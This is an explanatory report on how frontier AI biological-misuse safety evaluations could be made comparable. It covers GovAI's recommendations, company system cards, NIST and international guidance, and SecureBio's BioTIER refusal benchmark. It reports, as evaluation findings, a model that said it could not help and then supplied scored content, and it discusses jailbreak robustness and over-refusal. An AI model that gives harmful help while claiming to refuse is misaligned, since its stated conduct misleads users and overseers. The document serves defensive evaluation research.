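# Making safety evaluations of frontier AI models comparable across companies and deployments

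## Safety evaluations of frontier AI and the proposal for a common standard

A safety evaluation of an AI model tests whether the model could help someone cause serious harm, or whether the protections around the model would prevent that. The companies that build frontier models, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, run these tests before a major release and publish results in documents called system cards or model cards. Each company chooses its own tests and decides what result would be alarming and how much to publish. Readers usually can't tell from the published material whether one company's model is better protected than a rival's. In June 2026, the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, made the most developed proposal for changing this. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological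 Misuse* covers only biology, the field in which several companies already say that their models may be dangerous.

### From missing capabilities to working safeguards

Companies test for dangerous abilities because their own policies commit them to it. Several began publishing such policies in September 2023, and sixteen agreed to do so at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024. By December 2025 twelve companies had published one, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Nine of the twelve policies set capability thresholds, levels of ability at which a model needs stronger protection. The company promises to test the model and, if it has reached a threshold, to add safeguards or hold back the release. Most of the policies cover the risk of a model helping with biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI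 research.

A company can argue that a model is safe to release because it lacks dangerous capabilities, or because safeguards will stop people from misusing the capabilities it has. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, a 2025 post on the AI Lab Watch blog, describes a shift from the first argument to the second. Until that spring, the companies said that their models lacked dangerous biological capabilities. Between May and August 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI each said that their most powerful model might have them. In the GPT-5 system card, OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm, but it treated the model as potentially capable and turned on the safeguards as a precaution.

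After that switch, a capability test alone can no longer show whether a release is safe. If the model can help someone cause harm, safety depends on the filters that block harmful answers and on the security that prevents theft of the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained network. Evidence about those protections was uneven from the start. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* found decent evidence from Anthropic and OpenAI that their filters were robust, though not a full argument for safety, and almost no information about safeguards in Google DeepMind's report. This was one observer's reading in 2025, but GovAI started from much the same complaint a year later, that there is no agreed way to judge whether safeguards work, how they compare, or how they should tighten as models improve.

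### Three kinds of evaluation

People use the word "evaluation" for quite different experiments. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit that also works on biological threats, provides useful definitions in *AIxBio Technical Working Group on Evaluation Practice*, the work programme of a group in which evaluators from China, the European Union, the United Kingdom and the United States compare methods.

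A **capability evaluation** measures how well a model, or a system built around it, performs specified tasks. One example is OpenAI's TroubleshootingBench. Scientists with doctorates wrote down 52 laboratory procedures they had used themselves, then wrote three questions about each. In each question, a small mistake has ruined the experiment, and the model must find and fix the mistake. Twelve other experts took the test, and in its system card for GPT-5.5 (April 2026), OpenAI uses their 80th-percentile score, 36.4%, as the threshold to watch for in models.

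A high score on such a test is good evidence that the model can do the tasks. A low score is much harder to interpret, because it helps rule out an ability only if the test was sensitive to that ability and the testers worked hard enough at elicitation, which means getting the model to show its best performance. OpenAI calls its own results a lower bound for this reason. Refusals can also lower scores. OpenAI's models sometimes declined to answer questions on a multiple-choice test of hands-on knowledge, so the company published a second set of scores that counts every refusal as a correct answer. Without that correction, refusals would look like a lack of knowledge.

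A **safeguard evaluation** tests whether particular protections prevent or limit harmful help under stated conditions. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) put 542 biology questions to 52 models. Experts had judged that a model should refuse 398 of the questions when an ordinary user asks them, and should answer the other 144. Compliance with the 398 dangerous questions varied by more than 90 percentage points across models. A refusal in this test is evidence about the protection in the tested configuration, but it does not show whether the model still has the dangerous knowledge. Because the researchers asked their questions directly, without trying to trick the models, a refusal also does not show how well the protection would hold against a determined user.

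An **uplift study** compares how well people do a task with and without AI help. Marshall and colleagues summarise a randomised trial in which novices attempted laboratory procedures relevant to virology, some of them with language models from mid-2025. The trial found no statistically significant overall benefit from the AI, though it found signs of a benefit on individual steps. So many participants in both groups failed to complete the whole workflow that the trial had limited power to detect a difference, and its null result is weak evidence that no difference exists. Of the three designs, uplift studies come closest to measuring what people worry about, but they are slow and expensive, and companies have moved on to better models by the time the results appear.

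NTI states that none of these evaluations directly measures biological risk. To infer risk from a score, an analyst needs a threat model that specifies who the attacker is, where they get access to the AI, and how harm would follow. The analyst also needs evidence that the measured ability removes a real obstacle on that path or makes the harm worse. A model may score higher on virology questions every year while attackers are still held back by a lack of materials or practical skill. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 similarly acknowledges that how measured uplift translates into real-world risk depends on practical laboratory knowledge and the difficulty of acquiring materials, both of which are hard to quantify.

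### Three models, three classifications

In the first half of 2026, three leading companies each classified a new model for biological danger. Anthropic protects Claude Opus 4.8 as a model that may have reached CB-1, its threshold for known chemical and biological weapons, but judges it to be below CB-2, the threshold for novel ones. OpenAI treats GPT-5.5 as "High" in biology and chemistry. Marshall and colleagues report that Google DeepMind placed Gemini 3.1 Pro below its critical capability level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and added safeguards as a precaution. The table shows the basis for each classification. Its threshold wording for OpenAI and Google follows METR's excerpts of their policies.

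| | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | May 2026 | April 2026 | February 2026 |
| Label | CB-1 protections, below CB-2 | High | Below the critical level |
| Whom the threshold concerns | People with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree | "Novices" with a basic relevant background | Actors with low to medium resources |
| What the AI would have to do | Significantly help them make or obtain, and deploy, weapons with serious catastrophic potential | Give meaningful help that enables them to create known threats | Give help that adds expected harm on a severe scale |
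| Point of comparison | The best AI models of 2023 | Tools available in 2021 | A world without generative AI |
| Biology tests | Five automated tests | Seven tests, plus two outside evaluators | A summary without detailed results |

The labels alone don't establish that Gemini 3.1 Pro is the least dangerous of the three, even though they suggest it. The same model can fall below Google's threshold and above OpenAI's, because Google's concerns expected harm in the world and OpenAI's concerns help to a novice.

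The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, is less concerned about the wording. In an issue brief on biosafety thresholds, it describes the companies' thresholds as typically slight variations on one core question, whether the AI significantly enables people with limited expertise to obtain, produce or deploy biological threats. This is a fair description of CB-1 and High, and a common standard could probably reconcile the two, but the tests are a bigger obstacle.

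Anthropic and OpenAI appear to share one biology test, a set of virology questions with images from the nonprofit SecureBio. Both give 22.1% as the expert baseline, though Anthropic calls it an average and OpenAI a median. Opus 4.8 scored 47%, and GPT-5.5 also beat the experts. The companies' other biology tests differ. To test skill with biological sequences, Anthropic had models predict how RNA sequences would function and design better ones, and compared them with 57 people from the field. Opus 4.8 scored above the 90th-percentile human on prediction but below the 75th on design. OpenAI asked GPT-5.5 to pick the one working protein from five near-identical candidates. It succeeded 0.4% of the time, and OpenAI had set its level of concern at 50%. These results don't show which model is better at the underlying biology.

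The companies also relied on different kinds of evidence. Anthropic ran only automated tests on Opus 4.8, with no expert red-teaming (hands-on attempts by specialists to draw out harmful help) and no uplift trial. It reasoned that Opus 4.8 was no more capable overall than Claude Mythos Preview, which it had already judged to be below CB-2, so the classification of Opus 4.8 rests largely on evaluations of Mythos Preview. Comparisons between models can be unreliable even within one company. On one test, Opus 4.8 succeeded for seven of ten pathogens and Mythos Preview for none. Anthropic attributes this gap mainly to a grading script that wrongly penalised a reasonable approach by Mythos Preview.

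OpenAI brought in two outside evaluators, SecureBio and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. SecureBio tested pre-release versions with the biological content filters off and found expert-level knowledge, but did not systematically test how well the safeguards resist circumvention. Outsiders had far less information about Gemini 3.1 Pro. The commentary *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose* criticizes Google for giving only a quick summary of its safety-framework tests. According to that summary, the model reached several "alert" thresholds, which serve as early warnings, but Gemini 3 Pro had already reached all of them.

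Companies can also change their thresholds. "Below CB-2" didn't mean quite the same thing in May 2026 as it did in April, because Anthropic rewrote CB-2 shortly before releasing Opus 4.8. A model used to reach the threshold if it could significantly help threat actors make weapons with damage far beyond that of COVID-19. Now it must be able to stand in for one of a small number of world-leading specialists when a well-resourced team uses it. Anthropic calls this a clarification, while the commentary *Claude Opus 4.8* calls it a weakening because the new threshold is strictly harder to reach. The commentary is right that the kind of help that counts is now much narrower, but the new threshold isn't strictly harder to reach, because the required damage has dropped from far beyond that of COVID-19 to comparable with it.

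Several newer models carry the same labels. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) rates all three models in the family High, including the cheapest. According to its Transparency Hub, Anthropic treats Claude Opus 5 as having CB-1 but not CB-2 capabilities and gave Claude Sonnet 5.5 the same protections. Anthropic also concluded that the more powerful Claude Mythos 5.1 does not cross CB-2, this time after tests with human participants as well as automated ones, according to the independent *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*.

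The evidence behind the label "High" has changed. OpenAI applied it to GPT-5 as a precaution. For GPT-Rosalind-5.5, a version of GPT-5.5 with further training for the life sciences, OpenAI reports that the evaluations met its threshold for High. A reader who sees only the label can't tell whether it reflects a measured result or a precaution.

Legislation has so far let companies write their own definitions instead of supplying common ones. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they define and assess their thresholds, and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI has signatories define their own tiers of risk, as METR's excerpts from both texts show.

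### The GovAI report

Bhuvana Sudarshan and Luca Righetti wrote the GovAI technical report. GovAI describes Sudarshan as a research scholar with a doctorate in bioengineering who works on threat modelling for biological risks from AI. Righetti also co-authored the randomised trial with novices in the laboratory. The report received extensive feedback but was not formally peer reviewed. It represents its authors' views rather than GovAI's, and it does not bind any company.

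Sudarshan and Righetti concentrate on safeguards and leave the capability thresholds largely to the companies. They organise their proposals around four principles: comparability across companies (recommendations 1 and 2), attention to the setting in which people use the model (3), treatment of safeguards as something that changes over time (4 and 5), and the preservation of legitimate science (6 and 7). In short form, GovAI's recommendations ask developers to:

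1. Report how safeguards perform on shared benchmarks, with separate figures for each category of biological risk and for harmless prompts that the safeguards wrongly block.
2. Report robustness in a standard way, including how easily someone can bypass the safeguards and how the model performs afterwards.
3. Judge the safeguards separately for each major deployment, since one model may come with different protections on different platforms.
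4. Specify how safeguards must strengthen as biological uplift grows within a single capability tier.
5. Report how the company reassesses and updates its safeguards when new findings emerge.
6. Introduce trusted-access programmes, which give vetted researchers capabilities that the public doesn't get.
7. Add compensating oversight wherever such a programme relaxes the restrictions on a model.

The fourth recommendation applies directly to the 2026 classifications. OpenAI places GPT-5, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 all in its High tier, although each improved on the one before, so readers cannot tell from the label alone whether the protections kept pace.

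Sudarshan and Righetti say that developers can act on all seven points now, but that the seven don't make up a complete method. Current evaluations mostly examine model-level safeguards, such as refusals. They don't cover all the other layers of protection, which include controls on who gets an account and monitoring after release. For those layers, Sudarshan and Righetti offer a preliminary framework, a list of questions an evaluator would have to answer. They also sketch how the answers could combine into composite "safeguard levels", which would rate a deployment by the kinds of attacker its protections can stop.

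## When two evaluation results can be compared

GovAI's first recommendation is that developers report results on shared benchmarks. Sharing a benchmark isn't enough to make results comparable, because two evaluators can give the same model the same questions and get different scores. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) notes, in an assessment reproduced in *Caisi states open models lag behind the American frontier*, that its scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software engineering, tend to be lower than other evaluators' scores. CAISI thinks the likely causes are differences in the system prompt, the software around the model and the number of tokens (units of text a model reads and writes) that each evaluator allowed.

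### What a result describes

The working group that NTI convened with Concordia AI, a Beijing-based AI safety organisation, bases its August 2026 programme on this definition: a result describes how a specified AI system performed under a specified procedure. The system consists of the model, its system prompt (the standing instructions it receives), its reasoning settings, its tools, the software that steers it through a task, and its safeguards. The procedure covers the tasks, the evaluators' access, the resources they spent on elicitation, the scoring rules, and the baseline.

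Changing any of these parts can change a score without a new model release. NTI gives the example of reasoning effort, the setting that controls how much a model works through a problem before answering. Running a model on "high" instead of "max" can change its score, and evaluators don't always report which they used. The model's name may not identify the system either. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 August update* describes two versions of GPT-5.6 Sol in use at the same time, a new one in ChatGPT and an older one in the coding product Codex.

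Whether two results are comparable depends on the claim they are meant to support. They are comparable for a given claim if the systems and procedures match in everything that could affect the score, except what the claim is about. An evaluator should therefore change only the model to show that one model knows more virology than another, and only the filter to show that a new filter works.

Two evaluations rarely match exactly, so evaluators also need to know which differences they can tolerate if reported. NTI's group plans to work this out from published evaluations, but its programme doesn't yet contain the answer. The table below gives a provisional answer for one kind of claim, that one model is more capable than another. It combines NTI's list of parts with the international guidance discussed further down.

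| Part of the evaluation | Treatment | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, including version and subset | Hold constant | One subset may be easier than another |
| Scoring rules, grader, attempts allowed | Hold constant | Otherwise a gap may come from the grading |
| Safeguards on or off, and how refusals count | Hold constant | Refusals can look like ignorance |
| Human baseline | Hold constant if the claim mentions experts | An average and a median are different yardsticks |
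| Prompts, reasoning effort, tools | Match or tailor, depending on the goal, and report either way | A setting may suit one model and handicap another |
| Company that serves the model | Report | Providers may serve the same model with different capabilities |

Anthropic and OpenAI both appear to use the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions with images. SecureBio, which wrote the test, ran all 322 questions on a pre-release version of GPT-5.5 in April 2026, using the "xhigh" reasoning setting with OpenAI's biological content filters off. The model scored 52.0% and refused none of the questions. Anthropic reported 47% for Opus 4.8. Before concluding that GPT-5.5 knows more virology, a reader would need the same details about Anthropic's run.

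Researchers outside biology have reached similar conclusions. *Towards Apples to Apples for AI Evaluations* (2026) blames many misleading comparisons on evaluators who are inconsistent about which parts of a test they disclose. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), an audit of cybersecurity benchmarks, recommends publishing a specification for each scored task, because one for the whole benchmark is too coarse. Anyone collecting results could then limit comparisons to results with compatible specifications.

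Members of NTI's group may discuss only information that is already public, so if a company hasn't published its reasoning setting, the group can't ask for it. In such cases the group intends to state that the evidence supports only a comparison of task performance, or no direct comparison at all, and to name the study that would settle the question.

### Comparable scores and comparable conclusions

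Full disclosure can reveal that two evaluators tested different systems or used different procedures, but it can't establish that their tests measure the same thing. Two companies could fill in identical forms about their tests of "virology ability" even though one tests knowledge of textbook facts and the other tests whether a model can explain why an experiment failed.

**Construct validity** is the degree to which a test measures the concept it is supposed to measure. The Virology Capabilities Test is supposed to measure practical knowledge, including the tacit knowledge scientists pick up at the bench, but it uses written questions. It could measure the quality of a model's advice very well but still be a poor measure of what a novice could do with that advice. SecureBio also modelled a text-only molecular biology test on this one, and the same version of GPT-5.5 scored 56.2% on it, against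 52.0% for virology. These scores don't show that GPT-5.5 is better at molecular biology than at virology, because the molecular biology questions may be easier.

Evaluations that are easier to compare often have lower construct validity. According to Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, benchmarks are the only type of evaluation that is easy to compare quantitatively across companies and over time. They are also among the least direct measures of risk. Uplift studies measure risk more directly, but their results are harder to compare because each study has its own participants, tasks and control group.

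**Reliability** is the degree to which repeating a test would give the same score. SecureBio ran the virology test at least ten times and reports the 52.0% score with a margin of 0.3 points. A margin that small can only reflect differences between runs. Scores also vary with the choice of questions, and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), CAISI's parent agency, distinguishes this from variation between runs in its draft guidance on benchmarks. If the 322 questions were a random sample of all the questions SecureBio might have written, the choice of questions alone would give a standard error of up to about 2.8 points, roughly nine times the reported margin. A one-point lead could therefore be reliable on these 322 questions but still be weak evidence that the leading model is better at virology in general.

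Evaluators can reduce this second uncertainty by comparing two models question by question, since models often get the same questions wrong. NIST has also published a statistical method in its document AI 800-3 and illustrated it with results from 22 frontier models on three benchmarks. In many cases, the method measured the uncertainty more precisely than current techniques do.

Averages can hide another kind of unreliability. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), written by researchers who had tested 14 frontier models, points out that two models with identical accuracy can fail in different ways, one on the same tasks every time and the other on different tasks each run. The difference matters for misuse because a user can try again. Suppose both models succeed 70% of the time. If the first always solves the same 70% of tasks, a second attempt adds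 nothing. If the second has an independent 70% chance at every task, two attempts solve 91% of them on average, provided the user can recognise a success.

A test is **saturated** when it no longer separates the best models. If two models score 98% and 99%, the test lacks the harder questions that would tell them apart. A measure based on a test can saturate before the test itself does. SecureBio found that GPT-5.5 outperformed every human expert who took its virology test, as Gemini 3.1 Pro had already done. Both models are at the 100th percentile of experts, and any better model would be too, so the percentile can't separate them. Accuracy still can, because a score of 52% leaves plenty of room for higher scores.

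**Contamination** means that a model was exposed to the test material before the test. If answers leak onto the web and into its training data, a model may memorise them and score higher than it would on new questions of the same difficulty. This is a particular problem for comparisons over time, since newer models are more likely to have been trained on an old benchmark. Evaluators can keep their questions private. NIST went further in 2026 with a programme to test models on data they can't have seen, though PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* reports that it will start with models that handle images as well as text. Internet access during a test can also inflate scores, because the model may look up the answers. Smith's *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (2026) reports that CAISI regards the decision to allow it as particularly consequential.

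Even when two results pass all these checks, two companies may draw different conclusions from them because their threat models or thresholds differ, as Google's and OpenAI's do. NTI's group plans an exercise to identify the causes of such disagreements. Participants will decide what the same finding, under stated assumptions, implies for safeguards and release. If their answers differ, the group will try to establish whether they read the evidence differently, imagined different attackers, or applied different decision rules. This design is sensible because better measurement would resolve only disagreements about how to read the evidence.

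### The NIST draft and the international guidance

In January 2026, NIST published a draft of *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models* (AI 800-2) and took comments until the end of March. The practices cover choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the test, and analyzing and reporting the results. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes them as preliminary and voluntary.

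The Princeton University researchers list the four principles for designing a test in NIST's draft as comparability, external validity (how closely test conditions resemble real use), cost control and performance optimisation (NIST's name for elicitation). They wanted NIST to add reliability as a fifth principle and require several runs of each task, whereas the draft treats the number of runs mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. The four principles already conflict with one another. For example, an evaluator who spends a week finding the best prompt for one model improves elicitation but raises the cost and makes the result harder to compare with others.

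The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science addressed this conflict in guidance published in July 2026. The Network, formerly the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, brings together government institutes from the European Union and nine countries, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and Kenya. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) announced the guidance in *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), describing it as the Network's first, and expects it to make evaluations more comparable. The guidance builds on NIST's draft and is meant for outside evaluators who run existing tests.

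The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* separates scoring answers from generating them. Scoring should always use the same criteria and graders. Otherwise, a gap between two models' scores may only reflect differences in grading. If another AI model does the grading, evaluators should check a representative sample of its judgments against human ones.

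Whether evaluators should all generate responses with the same prompt depends on their aim. If they want to learn how models respond to a particular prompt, they should all use it. If they want to learn what a model can do, the Network says that they need to draw out its best performance, and a prompt that works badly with that model is little help. In either case, they should record the prompts, the reasoning effort, the company serving the model and whether safeguards were on. The company matters because some providers run compressed or misconfigured versions of a model. The Network advises evaluators to compare early results with published scores and investigate any large discrepancy.

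The guidance covers only automated capability tests, leaving out safeguard tests, uplift studies and the interpretation of results. Governments have therefore agreed on the part of the problem that GovAI largely leaves to companies, but not yet on the part it wants to standardise. The scoring rule is easy to apply to safeguard tests, because two such tests need the same definition of a refusal. The advice on tailoring is harder to apply, because it would mean choosing good attacks instead of good prompts.

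### Identical conditions or equal effort

If scoring stays fixed and prompts may vary, evaluators have to decide what a fair comparison requires. They could test every model under identical conditions or put equal effort into getting the best performance from each.

SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* argues that a score for one model means the same as a score for another if both come from the same evaluation in the same configuration. SecureBio follows this rule on its public dashboard, which covers nine companies and more than three years of models, by computing every score with one standardised pipeline. This approach lets other people repeat the test and prevents an evaluator from favouring one model by working harder on it. It is also affordable when there are dozens of models to test.

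But identical settings don't affect all models the same way. If a prompt asks for only a letter as the answer, a model that adds an explanation the grading software can't read will lose marks. Some settings also lack a common unit, since "high" reasoning effort at one company may involve far more computation than "high" at another.

The case for tailoring is strongest when a company wants to show that its model is *not* dangerous, because people who want to misuse a model won't restrict themselves to the evaluator's standard prompt. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, advises testers to match their elicitation effort to what realistic adversaries could achieve with their resources. It also recommends testing a version of the model with weaker safety restrictions and leaving a margin for elicitation techniques that people discover after release.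 But when the aim is to compare a new model with an older one, it lists consistent prompting across models as good practice.

Equal effort is difficult to define, though. Evaluators could count staff hours, prompts tried or money spent on computing, and two models could receive equal effort by one measure but not by another. An hour of work also achieves more for some evaluators than for others. The Frontier Model Forum tells testers to work closely with the teams that trained the model, which is easy for company staff but often impossible for outsiders. An outside evaluator who spends as long as the company did will therefore probably uncover less of what the model can do.

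Tailoring can also inflate a score. If evaluators adjust a prompt until it does well on certain questions and then report the score on those same questions, the result partly reflects their search. The Network calls this one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. It suggests splitting the questions into three separate sets, with a handful for exploration, 70–80% for tuning, and the remaining 20–30% for the final score, though it says these percentages are only a rule of thumb. This works well for large benchmarks but leaves too few questions for a precise final score on small ones. SecureBio's World Class Bio, a test of very rare expert knowledge, has 96 questions, so the final score would rest on 19 to 29 of them. For a model that gets about half of them right, the standard error would be around 10 percentage points, which is larger than most of the differences evaluators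 want to measure.

Much of this dispute goes away once the evaluator states what claim the result is meant to support. AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, which reports what Network members had agreed by early 2026, says that testers should aim for either best-case performance or performance in expected use, depending on the objective. A fixed configuration works well for following a trend across many models, but a low score under it is weak evidence that a model lacks a dangerous ability, because the model may have failed only because of the prompt.

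For that second claim, evaluators have to tune the configuration to each model, and they can keep the comparison reasonably fair by fixing the rules for tuning. Each model would get the same tuning questions and the same budget, then be tested on the same unseen questions and scored by the same grader. Publishing the score from a standard configuration next to the tuned one would help readers see how much of a lead came from the tuning.

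### When a model refuses to answer

Refusals complicate comparisons under either approach. Suppose a test has 100 questions. Model A answers all of them and gets 80 right. Model B refuses 30 and gets 63 of the other 70 right. Model B's accuracy is 90% on the questions it answers but 63% on the whole test.

| What the evaluator wants to know | Model A | Model B | Who leads |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often does a user get a correct answer? | 80% | 63% | A |
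| When the model answers, how often is it right? | 80% | 90% | B |
| How much would the model get right if it answered everything? | 80% | Between 63% and 93% | Unknown |

The last question is the one that matters for finding out whether the model has dangerous knowledge, and the test doesn't answer it. Model B would score at the bottom of its range if it knew none of the 30 answers it withheld, and at the top if it knew them all. It would overtake Model A if it knew at least 18. OpenAI publishes a second score that counts refusals as correct, which gives the top of this range. That is a cautious choice for a company trying to rule out a danger.

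Model B's 90% covers only the 70 questions it answered, while Model A's 80% covers all 100, so comparing the two scores doesn't remove the effect of the refusals. Suppose the 30 questions Model B refused were also the hardest, and Model A got 14 of them right and 66 of the other 70. Model A would then lead by 94% to 90% on the 70 questions that both models answered. A fair comparison needs either only those 70 questions or, better, a version of Model B that doesn't refuse.

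In SecureBio's April 2026 report on GPT-5.5, the ranking of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 on World Class Bio depends on whether refusals count as wrong answers. The older GPT-5.4 refused about 16% of the questions and scored 57.2% on the rest, while GPT-5.5 refused 4.9% and scored 53.2% on the rest. If refusals count as wrong, GPT-5.4 drops to about 48% and GPT-5.5 stays above 50%. In SecureBio's test on human pathogens, Claude Opus 4 beat GPT-5.5 on the questions that it answered, but it refused more than 90% of the test.

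The two OpenAI models may not have been tested under the same conditions, because GPT-5.5's content filters were off. GPT-5.4's refusals on the refusal benchmark BioTIER included those made by safety classifiers, so SecureBio drew no clear conclusion about how accurately GPT-5.5 would refuse in deployment. Testing with the filters off was suitable for measuring knowledge but not for comparing protections.

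Evaluators also have to decide what counts as a refusal. In SecureBio's protein design tasks, GPT-5.5 sometimes said it couldn't help and then continued with material that earned points. On one task, every run contained a refusal statement, and the model still scored above zero. SecureBio's corrected scores exclude all such runs. An evaluator who marked only the final output would have reported a different number for the same behaviour, so two tests must define refusal the same way for their results to be comparable.

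These choices also affect comparisons over time. SecureBio combines several of its tests into a Bio Capabilities Index, and some newer models score lower on it than older models from the same family. SecureBio attributes the drop to added safeguards that make the newer models refuse risky tasks. A reader who took the index as a measure of knowledge alone would conclude that those models had become less capable, and might then argue for relaxing the safeguards that lowered their scores.

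SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* covers a version of OpenAI's model without safeguards and the version that OpenAI planned to launch. On a task about screening DNA orders, the version without safeguards set a new record, and the launch version refused outright. The first result is suitable for comparing what models can do, and the second for comparing what they will do for a user who asks directly.

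## Shared tests of how models refuse dangerous requests

In Recommendation 1, GovAI asks developers for each model's results in each category of biological risk and its false-positive rate, the share of harmless prompts wrongly blocked. The closest thing to a shared benchmark of this kind is BioTIER, which SecureBio released in July 2026, a month after GovAI's report.

### What a single refusal rate hides

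BioTIER has 542 prompts, of which a model should refuse 398 and answer 144. If a company published only the share of all prompts that its model handled correctly, a useless model that refused everything, including questions about cell biology, would score 73%. Google's Gemini 3 Flash refused 54.3% of the dangerous prompts, so it would score lower, at about 66%, even if it answered every harmless one.

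Separate refusal rates for dangerous and harmless prompts solve that problem, but the rate for dangerous prompts can still mislead. SecureBio puts 249 dangerous prompts in its most dangerous category and 149 in a less dangerous one. A model that refused all 249 of the most dangerous prompts and answered the rest would refuse 63% of the 398 prompts. Another model that refused all 149 of the less dangerous prompts but only 100 of the most dangerous would have the same refusal rate, yet it would help with 60% of the most dangerous requests.

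### How BioTIER works

Marshall and colleagues, who built BioTIER at SecureBio, sorted the prompts into three risk sets according to who should get an answer.

| Risk set | Prompts | Content | How a model should respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe Avoidance | 249 | The narrowest and most dangerous topics, such as turning pathogens into weapons | Refuse everyone, except specially vetted people who test safeguards |
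| Biomedical Dual-Use Research of Concern | 149 | Research methods with legitimate uses and notable potential for misuse | Refuse the public, answer verified scientists |
| Related Biology | 144 | Ordinary biology, and general questions about sensitive subjects | Answer everyone |

Fifteen experts with doctorates wrote every prompt by hand. A prompt entered the benchmark only after three rounds of review and a consensus among the reviewers. The researchers then used language models to look for topics and styles the set covered poorly, and the experts wrote more prompts to fill the gaps. The prompts range from casual to academic in style and from blunt requests to questions embedded in a research scenario, so a model that reacts only to alarming words should do badly.

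Each set divides into themes, 53 in all. Ten of the 24 harmless themes, such as the history of biological weapons treaties, are close to the boundary with dangerous ones, because a test that used only obviously innocent questions would miss most over-refusal. The researchers also tagged the 174 dangerous prompts that involve select agents, the pathogens and toxins on official control lists. A company could report its score on those prompts separately and connect it to existing biosecurity law.

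Marshall and colleagues sent each model one prompt at a time, with no tools, worked examples or follow-up conversation. They used the highest publicly available reasoning setting for models that had one. They ran every prompt ten times, producing 5,420 responses per model, because a model may refuse a prompt on one run and answer it on the next.

The researchers recorded a refusal if the company's system reported that it had blocked the request. Otherwise, three small language models (GPT-4.1 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5) voted on whether the response contained the specific content requested. They counted a partial answer with warnings as an answer, and general background without the requested content as a refusal. The three graders agreed on about 96% of the responses they judged. If a response was empty, the researchers graded the model's reasoning when they could recover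 it and recorded a refusal when they couldn't, so a technical fault could occasionally be recorded as a refusal.

### Results from 52 models

Between 6 April and 24 June 2026, Marshall and colleagues ran the test on 52 models from ten developers. The models refused anywhere from 5.6% of the dangerous prompts (DeepSeek-V3.1) to 96.4% (Claude Sonnet 4.6). Models from the same company sometimes differed nearly as much as models from different companies.

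| Developer | Highest refusal rate | Lowest refusal rate |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4.6, 96.4% | Claude Sonnet 4, 28.1% |
| xAI | Grok 4.20, 80.2% | Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning, 77.3% |
| OpenAI | o3-pro, 76.1% | GPT-4 series, from about 11% |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 3 Flash, 54.3% | Gemini 2.5 series, from about 9% |
| Mistral | 10.2% | 9.1% |

These figures are from the first run, and they go out of date quickly. When SecureBio retested four of the models in July, the results for three had changed by at least 12 percentage points.

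A company's name is a poor guide to how its models behave. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, refused 41.1% of the dangerous prompts, while the Opus models of the same generation and later refused more than 90%. Marshall and colleagues attribute the gap to Anthropic's practice of putting its strongest protections on its most capable models. That policy is reasonable if Haiku 4.5 knows too little to be dangerous, but a refusal rate doesn't measure how much a model knows. The bottom of the list also includes models as old as GPT-3.5 Turbo. A weak model's answers may contain little of use to anyone, so the scores are most useful for comparing models that are about equally capable.

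The four most cautious models, all from Anthropic, share a weakness that their overall scores don't show. Of the dangerous prompts each model answered, 42% to 45% came from a single theme of 12 prompts. (In this analysis, a prompt counts as refused only if the model refused it in at least seven of ten runs.) Claude Opus 4.8 refused 94.9% of the dangerous prompts overall but answered 10 of these 12. Other companies' models did no better on this theme. Thirty-six of the 52 models answered all 12, and none refused more than half. SecureBio doesn't name the theme, for safety reasons.

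Every company may have overlooked this theme. Or some may have considered it and judged it less dangerous than SecureBio's experts did, in which case the result reflects a disagreement about policy more than a gap in the safeguards. A developer with access to the prompts can find out which is true of its own models. This question would not have come up if Marshall and colleagues had published only overall rates.

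Only 10 of the 398 dangerous prompts were refused by all 52 models. Marshall and colleagues used principal component analysis, a statistical method that finds the main patterns in a large table of results, to see which prompts each model tended to refuse. The pattern corresponding to how often a model refused captured 61% of the variation. Another 10% partly reflected the kind of prompt, with Anthropic's models more likely than others to refuse conceptual questions as well as practical ones. Two models with the same refusal rate can therefore refuse rather different prompts.

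### A developer reports its own score

Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives BioTIER results in nearly the form that GovAI recommends. Beam, the company's first open-weight model, refused 64.6% of the dangerous prompts and answered 97.2% of the harmless ones. Reflection AI also split the dangerous prompts by risk set, and Beam was no more likely to refuse those on the most dangerous topics. It refused 62.9% of the Catastrophe Avoidance prompts and 67.3% of the less dangerous dual-use prompts.

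The abstract of the same document has a more flattering figure: Beam refuses or redirects 88.9% of harmful requests. That figure comes from Reflection AI's own test and averages over many kinds of harm. The two tests use different prompts, so the gap between 88.9% and 64.6% doesn't measure anything precisely. But a reader who saw only the 88.9% figure would probably expect stronger protection in biology than BioTIER found.

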